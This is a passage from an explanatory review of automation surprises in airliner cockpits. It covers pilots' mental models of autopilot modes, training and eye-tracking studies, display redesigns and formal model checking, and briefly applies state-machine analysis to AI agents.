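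Of the five events, every pilot received the one about a turn after take-off, and half of the pilots received each of the other four. The researchers encouraged the pilots to list as many explanations as they could, but most gave one or two. To be acceptable, an explanation had to identify an accurate cause rather than just suggest a remedy, but it did not have to describe how the cause produced the behaviour.

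| Event | A cause the pilot could give | All explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the localizer beam | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| The aircraft ignores a new, lower altitude and keeps climbing | The autopilot had already begun capturing the previous altitude | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| The aircraft will not turn just after take-off | The autopilot holds the runway track until a set height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
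| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| The aircraft misses height limits in a correctly programmed descent | The computer's path was not achievable from the aircraft's position, height and speed | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of correct answers as 19% to 86%, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots mislabeled as percentages. In the results, 19 pilots explained the descent and 86 explained the take-off turn, and the percentages range from 21% to 83%.

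The event that is easiest to explain also occurs in manual flying. A pilot who approaches the localizer too fast and too steeply will overshoot it, so the autopilot's difficulty is familiar. The take-off turn has no such parallel, because a pilot flying by hand can turn early. To explain that event, the pilot has to remember a restriction built into the autopilot, and most cockpits do not display the height at which it ends.

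The two hardest events depend on calculations inside the flight management system. When the runway changes, the computer may not be able to connect the old route to the new approach, so the aircraft stays on its last valid heading. The same change works if the pilot makes it before a waypoint that both approaches share, so to the pilot it seems to work on some days and fail on others. During the descent, the computer sometimes warns that the aircraft will miss a limit and sometimes doesn't.

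Mauro and colleagues concluded that understanding falls as the automation becomes more complex. Five events are too few to separate the effect of complexity from other differences between them, such as how much of the answer the wording revealed. Explaining an event in writing is also different from handling it in flight. Still, for each of the two hardest events, more than half of the pilots who received it gave no acceptable explanation, even though they didn't have to fly at the same time.

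Pilots' performance had no statistically significant relationship with their flying hours, their time in automated aircraft or the source of their automation training, and the slight trend for time in automated aircraft was negative. Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in such aircraft and first officers about 2,100. The captains rated the flight management system as somewhat more understandable than the first officers did, but they explained its behaviour no better. Javaux's account would predict these results.

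### Can training close the gaps?

Mauro and colleagues did not want pilots to study the engineering. They recommended teaching four things about each mode:

- what it controls, such as pitch or thrust
- which data it uses about the aircraft's current state, such as height from the captain's radio altimeter
- which targets it pursues, and whether they come from the mode control panel or the flight management system
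- what it will do when it reaches a target or fails to reach it

Pilots learn the last item least well from routine flying, because the automation usually reaches its targets. In the runway change, a pilot who had learned it would know that an aircraft with a gap in its route may continue on its present heading. Mauro and colleagues recommended the list but did not test a course based on it.

Boeing had started on something similar in 2000. Mumaw described the aim as a "simple but complete" mental model, beginning with vertical navigation on the 757 and 767. The written material had three linked levels. A pilot could start with a task, such as descending early, and read about its choices and traps. Links led from the task to the modes, where the material explained why each one exists, when to use it and how it can catch a pilot out. Further links led to general concepts, such as the computer's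 descent path. Boeing intended airlines to build their own training from this material, but had not yet tested whether it improved performance.

Other remedies targeted particular weaknesses. Javaux and Sherry (1999), in *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions*, proposed a computer tutor to help pilots remember rarely used conditions for mode transitions. Hutchins's group at UC San Diego found that A320 pilots struggled with the managed descent, then worked with an airline and Airbus to redesign the computer lesson on it.

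NASA researchers tested training that taught pilots how to monitor a flight rather than how each mode works (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*). They based it on sensemaking, the process of building and revising an understanding of a changing situation. In a one-hour session, pilots practised a repeating cycle of deciding what they most needed to know, finding the evidence, comparing it with what they expected, and deciding whether to act. They also practised telling the other pilot what they had concluded.

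Nineteen 737 first officers from a major US airline each flew two simulated descents before the session and two after it. The captain was secretly part of the research team and made planned mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode. Other problems came from air traffic control or the instruments. The researchers scored how well each first officer dealt with 15 such events in total, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.

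The average score rose from 2.80 before training to 3.23 after. Thirteen pilots improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The pilots did not solve the problems any faster after training. Those with more flying hours again had no advantage, and before training there was a slight trend for them to do worse.

There was no control group, so the improvement may have come from an hour's practice in the simulator or from growing suspicion of the captain. The gain was also uneven. On the two flights into Washington Dulles, pilots who had not yet been trained averaged 2.51 and those who had averaged 3.28. On the two flights into Las Vegas, the averages were 3.17 and 3.19. The trained and untrained pilots on each route were different people, and with only 19 pilots, differences in ability could explain part of this unevenness. Nobody tested the pilots again weeks or months later, so we don't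 know how much they would have forgotten by then. The result justifies a larger trial but not a change to every airline's syllabus.

Instructors give similar advice without waiting for trial results. In *Automation Surprises*, Trescott (2026) tells instrument pilots to keep the "next two things" in mind, including which buttons they will have to press. He warns that setting things up too early can cause a surprise, and that pilots need to know how to undo an error as well as how to do the task.

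### Is the cause in the pilot or in the situation?

Javaux and Mauro's group traced surprises to gaps in individual pilots' knowledge. Other researchers think it is a mistake to study the pilot alone. They treat the crew, the automation and the situation as one system, and a surprise as a breakdown in coordination within it. Both sides accept that pilots' mental models have gaps, but they disagree about how much the gaps explain and whether to focus on correcting pilots' understanding or changing the conditions they work in.

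De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a survey to try to decide between the two views. They represented the individual view with a model by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which operators trust the automation too much, stop checking it and lose track of what it is doing. This model suggests making operators less complacent. For the other view, they chose a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which crews continually fit what they see to what they expect and are surprised when the two no longer match. That model suggests giving crews practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

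Two hundred Dutch airline pilots answered, and 180 described their most recent automation surprise. De Boer and Dekker compared the answers with three predictions that they had drawn from the models:

- Parasuraman and Manzey's model implied that a surprise would sharply reduce trust. In fact 59% of the pilots reported no change, and only 9% reported a loss in the upper half of the scale.
- The same model implied that an alert or a colleague would usually reveal the problem. But 89% of the pilots had noticed it themselves.
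- It also implied that pilots would blame too much trust or poor situation awareness. They blamed these in 12% and 8% of answers, while 63% of the surprises involved what the pilot called a system malfunction.

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points. Each point is weaker than it looks.

The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and the same survey suggested that each met about three automation surprises a year. They would learn little from another one, so their trust could stay level even if their first few surprises had lowered it.

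De Boer and Dekker's figure for noticing depends on their question, which asked about the last time a pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and so selects for events that the pilot noticed. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) instead used 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to a national safety database in 2012. Air traffic controllers noticed 20% of these before the pilots or at the same moment, and they were first to notice 63% of the deviations from course. None of the Dutch pilots credited a controller with noticing the problem. The US reports probably overstate the controllers' share, since a pilot has more reason to file a report after a controller has spotted a deviation. A pilot who notices a problem unaided may also notice it late, and De Boer and Dekker's comparison did not include the delay.

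The percentages for causes are calculated from different totals. The 63% is a share of the 180 events, but the 12% for too much trust is 38 out of 315 answers, because pilots could tick several causes. As a share of events, it is 21%. The 19% for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems is almost certainly a share of events, because if it were a share of answers, the published figures would leave only about three answers for the other five options on the form. Pilots therefore blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge only slightly higher, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

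The conclusion about causes therefore rests on the 63% who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker reinterpreted these answers as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. This is reasonable for many of the events but probably not for all. In 24% of the 213 cases where Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger, it appeared to be the automation or another aircraft system, though the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm a fault. Even if all the Dutch pilots who blamed a malfunction were mistaken, their misunderstanding would still be a gap in each individual's mental model. The survey gives some evidence against complacency as the main cause of surprises, but it cannot show that the cause lies outside the individual, because it recorded only what pilots remembered and believed.

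Trippe and Mauro's reports give better support for looking for causes beyond the pilot. Pilots' own errors in operating the automation set off 66% of the surprises with a known trigger. In 72% of those cases, the pilot was responding to an instruction from air traffic control or, less often, a problem with the equipment. In a typical case, a controller changed the route, the pilot entered the change incorrectly, and the aircraft later turned the wrong way. Better knowledge of the flight management system, a display of the path the computer was about to fly, or an arrival procedure with fewer late changes might have prevented the mistake. Trippe and Mauro recommended working on all three.

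## Why do pilots miss what the displays tell them?

Mode annunciations name each new mode as it becomes active, so a good display could make up for a gap in a pilot's mental model. But displays sometimes leave out information the pilot needs. Most cockpits, for example, do not show the height at which the autopilot will accept a turn after take-off. At other times the display shows the information, but the pilot doesn't look at it, or looks at it without understanding what it means for the flight.

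These failures need different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart afterwards. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a Boeing 737 crew that flew into another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading. The turbulence switched the automation from Heading Select to a mode that does not follow the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened. The captain's report does not make clear whether both pilots failed to look at the annunciation or one of them looked and did not take it in.

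### Twenty 747 pilots and an eye tracker

To tell whether pilots missed something because they didn't look or because they didn't understand, researchers have to record where pilots look. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) did this in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, using data they had collected by early 2000. According to Mumaw's description that February, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The other pilot on each trip also acted as an experimenter. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

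*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also gives the main results. It reports that the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display, 25% looking at the map and only 2.5% looking at the mode annunciations. They preferred to watch the speed, height and attitude of the aircraft itself.

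Spending 2.5% of the time looking at the annunciations is less neglectful than it sounds, because a short label takes very little time to read. The average glance lasted 0.4 seconds, so the pilots looked roughly 225 times an hour, or once every 16 seconds. It matters more whether they looked when a mode changed and how they interpreted the change. They often failed to check that a mode they had just selected was active, and they often missed automatic changes.

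Three times during the flight, the researchers replaced an annunciation with one that did not fit the situation: a pitch mode in the climb, another pitch mode early in the descent and an autothrottle mode later in the descent. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false annunciation. One pilot noticed that something was wrong with the one early in the descent, and nobody who looked at the other two noticed anything wrong.

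The test was harsh because the false labels had no effect on the aircraft, so a pilot who checked the speed and height would have found them normal. But another event in the same flight did affect the aircraft. Air traffic control changed the cruising altitude, and when the pilot typed in the new figure, Vertical Navigation switched to a submode labelled VNAV ALT. In this submode the aircraft holds its altitude and does not begin its descent at the planned point. The pilot must take an extra step to restore VNAV PTH, the submode that follows the computed path.

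*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why it had not descended. The nine may not have registered which submode the label named, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it implied. More prominent lettering might help pilots register the submode, but it would not help them understand what it implies.

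### How many mode changes go unchecked?

In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006), Björklund and colleagues measured more directly how often pilots check mode annunciations. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a 737 simulator, and the researchers recorded 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at the annunciation within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%. The crews tracked the automation in various ways and relied little on the annunciations.

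The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot checked 65%, an average of about 60%, so the 40% seems to describe how often an individual pilot missed a change, not how often both did. If the two pilots' lapses were unrelated, both would miss only about 15% of the changes.

The two pilots' lapses may well be related. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying spent much less time on the attitude indicator and more on the main navigation instrument. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way instead of covering what the pilot flying had stopped watching. Jarvis did not measure mode checking, but the result is a reason not to count on the second pilot to catch whatever the first one misses.

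According to a 2004 Boeing paper quoted by Rosenkrans, pilots fail to detect 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around each new annunciation. The paper may not be independent evidence, since Mumaw was also an author of the 747 study. In other studies, pilots looked at the annunciations more often. In a 2015 experiment by Dill and Young, which Sarter also reviews, ten airline crews flew approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciations about every 9.5 seconds and the monitoring pilot about every 4.1 seconds. Pilots expect many mode changes during an approach, which may partly explain why these crews looked more often.

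### Expecting something to look for

Pilots look somewhere either because something there attracts their attention or because they expect to find something useful. The green box relies on attracting attention, and works only if the pilot notices it before it disappears. Mumaw called looking for expected information "knowledge-driven monitoring". For example, a pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to capture an altitude will look for the new annunciation at the right moment. But if pilots don't know that a mode can change by itself, they have no reason to check for a change, and may keep watching an airspeed that has not yet begun to drift.

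Pilots can miss a change on the display because they don't know enough about the automation to expect it. One participant in the focus groups that Sarter held for the FAA said that a good monitor must know "what's going to happen next, so you know where to look next". Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

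If expectation guides looking, pilots should check the modes they select themselves more often than the ones the automation selects. Björklund found no significant difference, perhaps because many automatic changes are routine and pilots expect them too. A pilot who has just pressed a button may also feel no need to confirm the result. But the button is on the mode control panel, and the main flight display may show a different mode from the one the pilot selected. Sarter's focus groups described pilots who kept their eyes on the panel while they entered a target.

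There is also some evidence that good monitors adjust where they look. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, analysed the eye movements of 19 first officers in simulated flights before and after NASA's one-hour monitoring course. Those who caught the planned problems seemed to look more at whichever display mattered most for the problem, switching between the flight display and the map. It is uncertain whether this helped them catch the problems, because a pilot who has already spotted a problem will naturally look at the display that shows it.

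### Norman's silent autopilot

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that critics should blame a lack of continual feedback, not automation itself. In one of his cases, a three-engined aircraft at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the wings level by gradually turning the control wheel to the right. Nobody in the cockpit noticed until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading and the captain looked around and saw the wheel. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

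Norman then imagined that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. In either case, the captain is leaving the flying to someone or something else. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Even without a diagnosis, the remark would be enough if it made the captain curious, as the flight engineer's comment about the fuel did.

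The wheel moved in full view of three people, so the information was available in the cockpit. But a slow movement is poor feedback when nobody is watching for it, and touch can sometimes work better. A pilot in one of Sarter's focus groups liked Boeing's moving throttles because a pilot with a hand on them could notice a change in the descent almost before the instruments showed it.

Norman's comparison is a thought experiment, and human colleagues can be silent too. He described a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 while the captain was flying by hand. The first officer said the approach was too low and got no reply. The silence did not seem strange because the captain rarely replied, but this time he was incapacitated and possibly dead. Norman used the case to show that silence is dangerous even without automation. The case also shows that feedback from a person depends on how a crew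 normally talk to each other.

He believed autopilots had reached the worst level of intelligence, high enough to take over the work but too low to comment on it or handle every abnormality. He wanted them made either simpler or more intelligent, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to design the right feedback. His example of bad feedback was an alarm that sounds at a single fixed threshold. US guidance for designers later included a limited version of his idea, suggesting a sound when the autopilot has to hold a sustained control input to compensate for an unusual condition, so the crew can take over before the autopilot disconnects.

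### Labels that describe the flight path

Conventional annunciations leave much of the interpretation to the pilot. To find out whether the automation is controlling airspeed, a Boeing 777 pilot first reads the autothrottle label. SPD means the autothrottle is controlling speed. HOLD or THR means it is engaged but not controlling speed, so the pilot must check whether the pitch mode is one that controls speed, and then whether the autopilot is on. The pilot may have to read three labels, and remember what each one means, to answer a yes-or-no question.

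Modes with similar labels can also behave differently. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) explains that on the MD-80, an older airliner, flight level change mode levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude but vertical speed mode does not. This is logical to an engineer, because a command for a constant rate of climb doesn't include an altitude, but a pilot who has just dialled in an altitude may reasonably expect the aircraft to level off there.

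Rosenkrans describes an attempt by Boeing researchers to start from scratch with a design that has only seven modes, which cover everything from taxiing to landing. The labels name what the aircraft is doing, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, and a preview line shows the effect of a new target. Pilots would no longer have to memorise separate rules for each mode.

Other designers made displays that draw the planned path. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a side view of the flight, built at MIT to address problems with mode awareness. Most advanced airliners now have a display of this kind. A participant in Sarter's focus groups valued it because it showed scattered speed and altitude targets as a picture, so pilots did not have to combine them from memory.

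A smaller change is to mark the numbers that pilots already watch. On a simulated 777 display, researchers at Cranfield University put a green border around each value that the automation was controlling. Twenty people, 12 of them qualified pilots, tried this version and the conventional one in five flight situations. With the borders, they looked at each point for less time and rated their workload lower. But their task was to call out changes in the text, and the researchers put little weight on whether they knew what the modes did. A shorter look also does not prove better understanding. In a study of five 777 pilots by Diez and colleagues (2001), which Sarter reviews, the pilots tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they could later recall.

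Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, concluded that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Manufacturers had still changed little on their newest aircraft. He blamed economics, because a new interface could mean more training, a greater risk of failing certification and the loss of a common type rating, which lets pilots qualified on one model fly a related one. His "plan B" keeps the existing displays and adds a small "interpreter" screen that shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. The work included only an initial evaluation, so the screen's effect on airline crews is unknown.

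### What an eye tracker cannot record

An eye tracker records where a pilot is looking but not what the pilot is thinking about. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a pilot can look at a display and fail to notice or understand what it shows. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and a pilot facing a display may be trying to work out a complicated radio message. People also overlook things they do not expect. In a well-known psychology experiment, almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. A pilot can also pay full attention to "VNAV ALT" but not know enough to draw the right conclusion.

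Pilots can also notice a mode change without looking directly at it, because they pick up some movements and changes from the edge of their vision. Björklund's 40% is therefore the share of mode changes that pilots did not check, which is not necessarily the share that crews did not know about.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. They consider the right control action the best single sign, because a pilot who restores VNAV PTH in time has probably seen the label and understood it. When the pilot doesn't take that action, eye tracking can show whether the pilot looked at the label, the pilot's remarks can show what he or she noticed, and questions can test what the pilot knows about the mode. The 747 study was valuable because it collected several of these kinds of evidence from the same pilots.

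Airlines are interested in using eye tracking for training because an instructor behind the crew can't see where they are looking. In a small experiment that Sarter reviews, seven pilots who received feedback on their scanning and saw recordings of accurate pilots' eye movements improved at a manual approach, compared with seven who did not get this training. In early 2024, she knew of no US airline that used eye tracking in training. One foreign airline hoped to collect enough data to support rules such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach. Zaal and colleagues doubt how far anyone can identify and teach fixed patterns like this, because the successful pilots in their study changed where they looked to suit the problem. A pilot could also follow such a rule exactly and still be surprised when the aircraft did not descend, like the nine who looked at VNAV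 ALT.

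## Can a mismatch between machine and mental model be found in advance?

Researchers found most of these misunderstandings in aircraft that were already carrying passengers. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) proposes looking for them while designers can still change the system. The method starts by describing the automation as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in, the events that can happen to it, and the transitions, or rules for how each event changes the state. For example, a lamp with a push button has two states (on and off), one event (a button press) and two transitions (off to on, and on to off).

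The analyst then describes what a pilot believes about the automation in the same form. A computer program applies the same events to both descriptions and checks whether they still agree on something that matters, such as whether the aircraft will level off. It tries every event in every reachable combination of states, a technique known as model checking. If the descriptions disagree, the program prints the events that led to the disagreement. A test pilot in a simulator behaves far more realistically than a list of rules, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

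### An aircraft that did not level off

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was cleared to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to ALT CAP, the mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

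The capture function had armed, but this autopilot disarms it on entering ALT CAP because ALT CAP then levels the aircraft off. When the captain turned the wheel, vertical speed mode replaced ALT CAP, so neither ALT CAP nor the capture function was active to stop the climb.

Rushby described the autopilot by which of four pitch modes is active and whether capture is armed. His imagined pilot tracks only whether the climb has a limit, and believes that a limit, once set, lasts until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. This mental model leaves out ALT CAP, a simplification that could be harmless.

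| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if already armed | Sets or cancels the limit |
| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed mode | Changes the pitch mode only | The aircraft climbs differently, to the same limit |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Changes the pitch mode only | The aircraft holds its height, and the limit remains set |
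| Aircraft nears the selected altitude with capture armed | Enters ALT CAP and disarms capture | Nothing changes |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Enters altitude hold if ALT CAP is active or capture is armed, and disarms capture | The aircraft levels off if a limit is set |

The autopilot will level the aircraft off if capture is armed or ALT CAP is active. The two descriptions match as long as the pilot expects a level-off in exactly those cases. The next table traces a climb to 10,000 feet, using illustrative altitudes.

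| Altitude | Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 ft | Climb begins | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| 6,000 ft | Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9,000 ft | Aircraft nears 10,000 ft | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9,200 ft | Pilot changes the rate of climb | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

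Rushby's program, Murφ, found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. It needed only the events of nearing and reaching the selected altitude, not numerical altitudes.

### Trying out repairs

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the same incident by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude. In the example climb, capture would then still be armed at 9,000 feet. When the pilot changed the rate of climb at 9,200 feet, the mode would return to vertical speed, but the aircraft would still level off, as the pilot expects.

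When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, it found a mismatch that Leveson and Palmer had not reported. Selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture, although the pilot would expect the limit to remain. After Rushby corrected that, the next search found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP would expect to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP, and the fourth search found no mismatch. That search covered only seven states: each of the three other pitch modes with capture armed or disarmed, plus ALT CAP with capture armed.

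A check that finds no mismatch rules out only the problems the analyst tested for. In the repaired design, if a pilot selects vertical speed mode near the target altitude, the autopilot may switch straight back to ALT CAP. Leveson and Palmer had warned about this kind of "ping-ponging". The pilot also loses the obvious way to cancel a level-off that has begun. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so his analysis demonstrates the method but does not certify a repair.

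Another possible repair is to display the hidden state. To test this, Rushby gave his imagined pilot a bad memory by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light and the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was correct after every action.

But Rushby's rules treat checking the light and moving a control as a single step, whereas in the original incident they were separate. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide from Hutchins's research, the pilot looked at the annunciations and reached for the wheel, and the mode changed before he touched it. The label "ALT" disappeared from the display, which showed that capture was no longer armed. If a light had gone out at the same moment, he would have had a tenth of a second to react.

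An airline could instead teach pilots that changing the vertical speed during ALT CAP cancels the level-off. This would correct the pilot's mental model, but it only helps a pilot who notices that ALT CAP has begun. The rule is also the sort of rarely used exception that Javaux expected pilots to forget.

### When no mental model is good enough

Training cannot help if the automation's behaviour depends on something the pilot has no practical way of knowing. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) analyses such a case in the autopilot of another widely used airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode towards 27,000 feet and enters capture mode at 25,000 feet. At 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a different altitude.

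| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 ft | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 ft | Climbs and levels off there |
| 25,500 ft | Descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 ft | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot stores the altitude at which capture mode began, in this case 25,000 feet. It will level off at any new altitude above that. If the new altitude is lower, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing.

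A crew encountered this behaviour in 1989. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

Rushby tested two mental models against this autopilot. A pilot might conclude from experience that the aircraft always goes to the newly dialled altitude, which is wrong for 24,500 feet. The training manual implied that the aircraft levels off only at an altitude still ahead of it, which is wrong for 25,500 feet. A better rule would have to use the altitude at which capture began, which the cockpit does not display. In theory a pilot could read it off the altimeter when the mode changed, but Rushby thought this unrealistic.

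Rushby concluded that the design was flawed. The crew had suggested preventing the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude if the pilot selects a lower one. This change would have prevented their error, but Rushby thought the autopilot would still be hard to predict. He preferred a light beside the altitude window to show whether the aircraft was going to level off, or a simpler rule in which turning the dial always sends the aircraft to the new altitude.

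### How much can an explanation leave out?

Rushby took the second autopilot from work by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who studied what users need to know and what the interface must show them. They compared the machine with a "user model", the simplified description that a user gets from training and displays. An adequate user model never leads the user to believe that the machine is in one mode when it is in another, never omits a mode change that the user can trigger, and never includes a change that the machine will not make. An adequate interface gives the user enough information to follow such a model.

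Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators*, used a related test called full control. They divided events into commands, which the user gives, and observations, which the machine produces and the user can see or hear. After every possible sequence of events, a full-control model has to meet two conditions:

- commands available on the machine = commands available in the user model
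- observations possible from the machine ⊆ observations expected in the user model

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The user therefore has to know exactly which commands will work, but may expect observations that never occur. The 737 crew who tried to select altitude hold while following the glideslope had a mental model that failed the first condition because it included an unavailable command.

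A program finds the smallest adequate model by merging states that the user doesn't need to distinguish. Combéfis and colleagues illustrate this with a semi-automatic vehicle transmission that Heymann and Degani had analysed. It has three low gears, two medium and three high. The driver moves a lever to change range. Within a range, the transmission shifts by itself, and the driver can hear it shift. The two medium gears merge into one state and the three high gears into another, because the lever works the same way in every gear within each of those ranges. The three low gears stay separate, because pushing the lever up from the low range can lead to either medium or high, depending on the gear. The driver therefore needs to track five states instead of eight.

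If one of the shifts between low gears is silent, no adequate model exists, because the driver cannot know which gear the vehicle is in. The pilots of the second airliner similarly could not know where capture had begun. The program outputs a sequence of events that shows the problem.

Under this method, an explanation can leave out any difference between machine states that never affects what the operator has to know. Somebody still has to decide what the operator has to know, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

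| System | States in the machine | States in the smallest user model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 | 5 |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 |
| Alarm clock, detailed version | 1,734 | 5 |
| Video recorder with tape counter | 3,352 | 2 |

The user model for the video recorder needs only two states because every command is available whenever the machine is switched on. The full-control test checks which commands are available, not what they will achieve, so the model omits how much tape is left, which matters to somebody about to record a long film. Analysts can add such facts to the test, and Combéfis and colleagues explain how to require the user model to track the current mode. This is essential for an autopilot, because the same button can work in two modes and do something different in each.

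The program found one smallest model for the alarm clock, but some machines allow several equally small models that group the states differently. Having fewer states does not make a model easier to learn, so a designer would still need to test the alternatives on people.

### Whose mental model, and how large a machine?

Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, but Rushby argued that he needed only beliefs a reasonable pilot might hold, not those of any particular pilot. Analysts can take these beliefs from a training manual or ask human factors specialists to suggest them. Rushby also proposed simplifying the manual's rules in the way Javaux's research predicts pilots will, or testing an Airbus A320 pilot's mental model against the larger A340 to find what a conversion course should stress.

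The choice of mental model affects what the search finds. On the second autopilot, the rule learned from experience and the rule in the manual led to opposite surprises. A mismatch with a plausible model is a good reason to examine the design, but finding none does not show that other pilots will understand the system. The comparison also doesn't account for whether pilots are too busy to look at the display or have trouble recalling what they know.

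The evidence that a mismatch can be found in advance is weaker than the examples suggest. Rushby started from two known incidents and already knew roughly where to look, and Barshi and colleagues compared models for the Boeing 737 MAX only after its accidents. The best evidence is the problem with altitude hold, which the search found in a proposed repair that two experts had already examined. That was a discovery about a design that was still on paper, though a very small one.

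The number of states is another obstacle, because every independent on-off setting doubles it, and 20 settings give more than a million. Rushby noted that programs of this kind routinely searched tens of millions of states in computer hardware and communication protocols. Analysts can also leave out detail, as he did by reducing altitude to 11 levels. But Combéfis and colleagues expected the size and complexity of real autopilots to challenge any formal technique. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the search with simulation so that each method could make up for some of the other's limits.

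### Systems that learn from data

An analyst can copy an autopilot's mode rules into a table because engineers wrote them, but a system that learns from data has no such list of rules. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model, an AI system that produces text piece by piece, is equivalent to a finite state machine if it can take only a limited amount of text into account. But the proof uses one state for every possible text of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and a limit of 1,000 pieces, the number of states would have about 4,700 digits. Nobody could write out a table that large, and its states would not correspond to modes that an operator could learn.

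One alternative is to build a small table of states from the system's observed behavior. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They reduced each step to a label such as "search" or "edit" and created one state for each label, plus a starting state. Across 12 collections of recorded runs, the resulting tables had only 7 to 43 states and could replay nearly all of the runs held back for testing. On one set of customer service tasks, a single table fitted the runs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues took this as evidence that the tools and instructions around a model shape the sequence of steps more than the model itself does.

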